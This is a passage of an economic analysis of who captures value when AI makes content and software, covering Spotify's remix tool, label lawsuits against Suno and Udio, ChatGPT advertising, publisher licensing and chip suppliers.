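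Renewals in 2027 and early 2028 will be the best evidence on business software. By then nearly every three-year contract signed before 2025 will have come up for renewal at a time when the customer could seriously consider building a replacement. If the renewal rate at a company like ServiceNow fell from 98% to below 90%, that would mean records and habits no longer hold customers. If renewals stayed steady at much lower prices, that would mean the threat of building a replacement was enough to lower prices. If customers are leaving, the results of smaller vendors of simple tools should show it first.

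If phone apps released since 2025 take a much larger share of spending than new apps did before vibe coding, some of the many new apps will have been hits, as Waldfogel's argument would lead us to expect. If downloads are still growing by 2–3% a year and developers are spending more on adverts in the app stores, Apple and Google will have gained from the crowding. If Amazon's marketplace raises its fee from 3% while handling a growing share of software sales, business software will have begun to follow the same path as music and games.

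## Who will control access to customers when AI makes the product

People who ask AI for a song or a simple app still need a service through which to reach it, and the company that runs that service could control access to customers as stores and streaming services do now. Today's platforms might keep that control by making works themselves. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT might take it instead, since their assistants already answer questions, recommend products and place orders. Owners of catalogues can demand payment from both groups because AI models learn from existing works. Both groups also need chips and computing power that only a few companies sell.

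### Platforms that make works themselves

A platform with its own AI can fill gaps in its catalogue without waiting for creators. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) models a platform that needs a certain amount of content in each of several fields, such as sport or pop music. It buys some of this from people and makes the rest with AI at almost no cost. But the AI learns from human work, so its output depends on how much the platform buys. If people supply x units, the AI adds μx^γ more, where μ measures how effectively the AI uses human work. Because γ is between 0 and 1, each extra unit of human work increases the AI's output by less than the one before.

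Suppose users want 100 units, γ is one half and μ is 5. The platform then buys 61 units from people, and AI supplies the other 39. If better AI raises μ to 20, the platform buys only 17 units from people. It always buys some, because AI learns the most from the first few units in any field. Ai and colleagues conclude that no field of human work disappears, but in this example creators sell about five-sixths less than if they supplied all 100 units.

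A platform may also buy more of one kind of work than its users want. Suppose they want 10 photos and 100 videos, a photo costs $1 and a video $10, and AI can turn x photos into 2√x videos. The platform spends the least if it buys 100 photos, uses AI to make 20 videos from them, and buys the other 80 videos from people. This costs $900, compared with $947 if it buys only the 10 photos users want.

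The result changes when a broker, such as a data company or a large publisher, stands between creators and the platform. Creators learn from big public contracts what their work is worth to the buyers, who can then no longer pay different creators different prices. In the model, the platform's revenue and total welfare fall. Music licences are mostly secret, so this part of the model is a poor guide to the labels' deals with AI companies.

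In that model the platform decides how much each creator produces, while YouTube and Spotify mostly accept what people upload. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (Chaimanowong, 2026) studies a platform that can't tell which uploads are AI-made. Each creator can make one work by hand, in their own style and at some cost, get one free from an AI that tends toward certain styles, or make nothing. The platform earns most when the mix of works matches the audience's mix of tastes.

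Suppose half the users want pop and half want folk, but 90% of what the AI makes is pop. If the number of users and the number of works matter equally in producing likes, the platform loses about 11% of its revenue when every creator switches to AI. A folk song would then earn 2.5 times as much as the average AI track, but people would go back to making folk by hand only if that covered their costs.

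A platform could pay creators a bonus based on the kind of work and how many similar works there are. This wouldn't require an AI detector, and Chaimanowong finds that it can raise the platform's profit. However, a 2025 study by Luo, Manzoor and Yang, cited in the same paper, found that compensation helps creators but that the platform earns most without it. Chaimanowong's model also allows each creator only one work, so it captures the damage from a worse mix of works but not the increase in their number. Still, it offers a reason why Spotify and Deezer have kept AI tracks out of their recommendations.

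Spotify's own AI product starts from songs people already like. Spotify plans to release a tool in early 2027 that lets subscribers make covers and remixes for an extra $4 or $5 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026). The original artists would receive the royalties. If 5% of Spotify's 290 million subscribers paid $5 a month, the tool would bring in $870 million a year, a little under 5% of Spotify's 2025 revenue.

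Universal, the independent labels' alliance Merlin, the music publisher Kobalt and Believe have signed licences for Spotify's remix tool, while Sony and Warner are still negotiating. Spotify's co-chief executive, Gustav Söderström, said in August that "we do not need a deal with all the majors". Spotify does need all of them for its streaming service. But hardly any subscriber will cancel because one song can't be remixed, so a label has lost most of its bargaining power when it negotiates over the tool.

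Artists can also refuse individually, and one person familiar with the plans said current stars had been harder to sign up than some veterans. Söderström argues that a fan's remix increases the original artist's share of the streaming pool. If the pool doesn't grow, part of that increase will come out of the shares of artists who refuse.

### What labels have won from AI music companies

Suno and Udio make whole songs from a written request. The three major labels sued both companies in June 2024 but have since taken different approaches. The table shows each label's position in early December 2026.

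| | Suno | Udio | Spotify's remix tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Suing | Settled, with a licence | Licence |
| Warner | Settled, with a licence | Settled, with a licence | Negotiating |
| Sony | Suing | Suing | Negotiating |

The main disagreement is about whether AI songs can leave the service that made them. Udio accepted what Universal calls a walled garden, in which users can't download their songs or release them elsewhere. Suno kept downloads when it settled with Warner in November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *After Universal, Warner, and Merlin deals, now Udio inks licensing agreement* reported that a Universal executive indicated these downloads were a key reason his company hadn't settled with Suno. A song that stays inside Udio can't compete for Spotify's royalty pool or supply tracks for streaming fraud. Universal therefore wants control over distribution as well as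 a fee.

In September 2026 Universal Music Group (2026) announced a licence with ElevenLabs, a company best known for AI voices, for another service where fans remix songs by artists who opt in. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) describes such licences as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers.

Suno released new models that month in partnership with Warner, Believe and the German music company BMG, and retired its old ones. It has also limited monthly downloads. Its product chief said the company had trained the new models from scratch, without any data from Universal or Sony, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). Universal and Sony argue in a new lawsuit that Suno found a roundabout way to use unlicensed music, according to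 Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

The labels' first suit covers 560 recordings and their second covers more than 60,000, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully copies, so the theoretical maximum is $84 million for the first suit and over $9 billion for the second. A settlement would probably be far smaller. In 2025 Anthropic, the maker of the assistant Claude, agreed to pay authors about $3,000 for each book it had taken from pirate libraries. At that rate, 60,000 recordings would cost $180 million.

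How a company got its copies may matter as much as what it did with them. The judge in the Anthropic case ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Suno has admitted taking audio from YouTube to train its models, and in August Universal and Sony added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection against downloading. Suno wants the court to pause the second suit until it has ruled on fair use in the first. Motions that could decide the fair use question are due on 22 June 2027.

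Courts elsewhere may move sooner. In July, Suno lost a case in Munich to GEMA, the German society that collects songwriters' royalties. Smaller catalogue owners are also suing. Reservoir has sued both Suno and Anthropic (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno and Anthropic sued by Reservoir over songs by Joni Mitchell*, 2026), and Suno also faces suits over songs by Elvis Presley and Eminem (Chen, *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*, 2026). Sony sued Udio for a second time in July (Moon, *Sony files another lawsuit against AI music generator Udio*, 2026). A judge has ordered Udio to give Sony, by 18 December, a sample of what users typed and what the AI produced (Bot Mutiny, *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs*, 2026). Such logs could show how often people used Udio to imitate Sony's artists.

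The catalogue view depends largely on whether Suno's new models were built without any music from Universal or Sony. If they were, and people like the songs just as much, then no single major label is essential to AI music the way each one is to a streaming service. A label could still charge for remixes of its famous songs, but it would have little to sell to a company that makes new ones. If the labels prove that their music was used, they will be in a much stronger position.

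Licensing deals don't guarantee that musicians get the money. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, is fighting Universal and Warner over who gets paid from the deals with Suno and Udio, according to *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts* (Houghton, 2026).

### Assistants that answer, recommend and buy

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In February 2026, ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about one subscriber for every 18 users, according to eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026). People can also use other companies' services without leaving the conversation, such as Canva to design slides and Instacart to order groceries, according to Sacra, a research firm.

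An AI assistant could weaken today's stores by comparing them for the user. Someone who asks for the cheapest copy of a game doesn't need to know which stores sell it. But if a price parity rule makes the game cost the same everywhere, the assistant can't find a cheaper copy, so the stores' contracts could protect them from this kind of competition too.

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026, and within 200 days tens of thousands of advertisers were spending at a rate of $1 billion a year. The system picks adverts to fit the current conversation. OpenAI argues in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that suggestions are worth most when someone is close to a decision. It labels the adverts and says they don't affect ChatGPT's answers.

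A billion dollars is still very little for an intermediary of this size. Google took in about $265 billion from advertising in 2024. The Information, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI has projected $110 billion in revenue from non-paying users through 2030. It adds that this figure presumably includes income from shopping and that advertising businesses tend to take a long time to build.

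Publishers have already felt the effect of assistants. Websites let Google copy their pages because it sent them readers, but a reader who gets a full answer has less reason to visit. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches where Google showed an AI summary, and in 15% of searches where it didn't. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because Google tends to show summaries for questions that a short answer can settle. But the two kinds of search would have to differ a lot to explain the whole gap.

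Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that click-through rates from AI systems to publishers' sites fell sixfold. Publishers that had licensed content to AI companies at first received many more clicks than others, but that advantage had almost gone by the end of 2025. Licensing therefore replaces some of the income publishers lose when readers stop visiting, but it does not bring those readers back.

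Most of the licences are confidential. The best-known one, between OpenAI and News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, was reportedly worth about $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. That averages about $50 million a year, less than 1% of News Corp's revenue. Only well-known publishers, usually with the money to sue, get such deals. Smaller publishers can try one of more than a dozen intermediaries that block AI crawlers or charge them for each page. Local newspapers and individual journalists earn almost nothing from this market, according to Brookings.

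Google doesn't need to pay for much of what it uses. A publisher that keeps its articles out of Google's AI answers also loses visibility in search, so few can realistically refuse, whereas a publisher loses little by blocking OpenAI. Google is thus carrying its existing power as an aggregator into a new product. Google and Microsoft also run parts of the licensing market that publishers turn to when their traffic falls. The Brookings commentary recommends laws that set licence rates or let publishers bargain together. Its author co-wrote the report behind it with the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, while Google and Microsoft are donors to Brookings.

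### Chips, computing and the companies that make models

Every AI answer uses computing power, and much of the money spent on it goes to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia had $57 billion in revenue and a gross margin of about 73%. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $20 billion, and its computing cost an estimated $9 billion or more, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That left at most about $11 billion for staff and everything else. OpenAI also projected capital spending of $115 billion by 2029.

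Nvidia profits by selling chips that AI companies need and can't easily get elsewhere. It isn't an aggregator, because each chip costs money to make and its customers are companies rather than the people who use AI. By Teece's reasoning, suppliers like Nvidia should capture the profits when AI products become easy to imitate. But Nvidia's position lasts only while alternatives are scarce. Google already trains its models on chips it designed, and other big buyers are developing their own.

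The AI laboratories face more competition in models than Nvidia does in chips. Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and run, and the best of these are months behind the leading American ones and much cheaper. A developer who needs a model to sort invoices can use one of them. This limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge for a model, but it has less effect on ChatGPT, because most people choose an app rather than a model.

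Two deals between Apple and Google suggest that access to iPhone users is worth much more than an AI model good enough to serve them. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. In January 2026 the companies announced that Google's Gemini models would support Apple's own AI, including Siri. Apple was reportedly going to pay about $1 billion a year, about a twentieth of what Google had paid.

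### Whether an assistant is an aggregator

ChatGPT clearly meets one of Thompson's three conditions, a direct relationship with its users. It does worse on another, that each extra user should cost almost nothing. Computing cost $9 billion in 2025, or $10 for each of 900 million users. Some of that went on research and business customers, but even if only a fifth went on answering ordinary users, that is $2 each, about twice what adverts now bring in per user. Google could give search away because each search cost it so little. OpenAI has to limit what free users get, which gives its rivals an opening. The cost of a given answer has fallen quickly, though, so this problem could shrink unless people keep asking for harder work.

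Only some suppliers join on ChatGPT's terms. Advertisers do, and so do companies that connect their apps to reach its users. Some publishers sell licences, while others block crawlers or sue.

People can also easily use several assistants. Asking a second one the same question takes a few seconds, and users don't have to move friends or purchases to it. Muppidi reported in *ChatGPT Nears 900 Million Weekly Active Users But Gemini is Catching Up* that Gemini's share of weekly app downloads rose in late 2025 after Google released a new model. Downloads don't show whether people left ChatGPT or simply added Gemini, but either would weaken ChatGPT's hold over suppliers.

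Memory, however, makes switching assistants harder. An assistant that knows someone's allergies, budget and half-finished projects gives better answers than one that doesn't, and connected email and calendar accounts make it more useful. A user can ask one assistant to write out what it remembers and paste the text into another, so memory is less of a barrier than a $900 audiobook library. But few people may bother, just as few change their default search engine.

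Default placement could matter more than an assistant's memory of its users. Google can put Gemini in Android phones, its browser and its search page, while OpenAI has to persuade people to install an app. Apple and Google control the app stores, and Apple takes a commission on ChatGPT subscriptions bought on an iPhone. A company whose assistant people reach through another company's device may pay for access, as Google has paid Apple.

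An assistant would look more like an aggregator if shops paid for a place in its recommendations, or accepted a commission on each sale because leaving would cost them more. Adverts kept separate from its answers are weaker evidence, since newspapers sold those too. Researchers could look for undisclosed paid placement by asking an assistant the same shopping questions before and after a seller starts to advertise. If the seller's products moved up without getting better or cheaper, the seller would be buying its place, even if the recommendations weren't labelled as adverts.

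An assistant's power over sellers depends just as much on whether its users compare prices. Suppose an assistant offers a hotel room for $200 that costs $180 on the hotel's own website. If most people look elsewhere and find the lower price, the hotel can sell to them directly and refuse to pay the assistant much. If nine in ten accept the first offer, the hotel can't reach those customers any other way. The assistant could then take most of the $20 and ask for more the next year.
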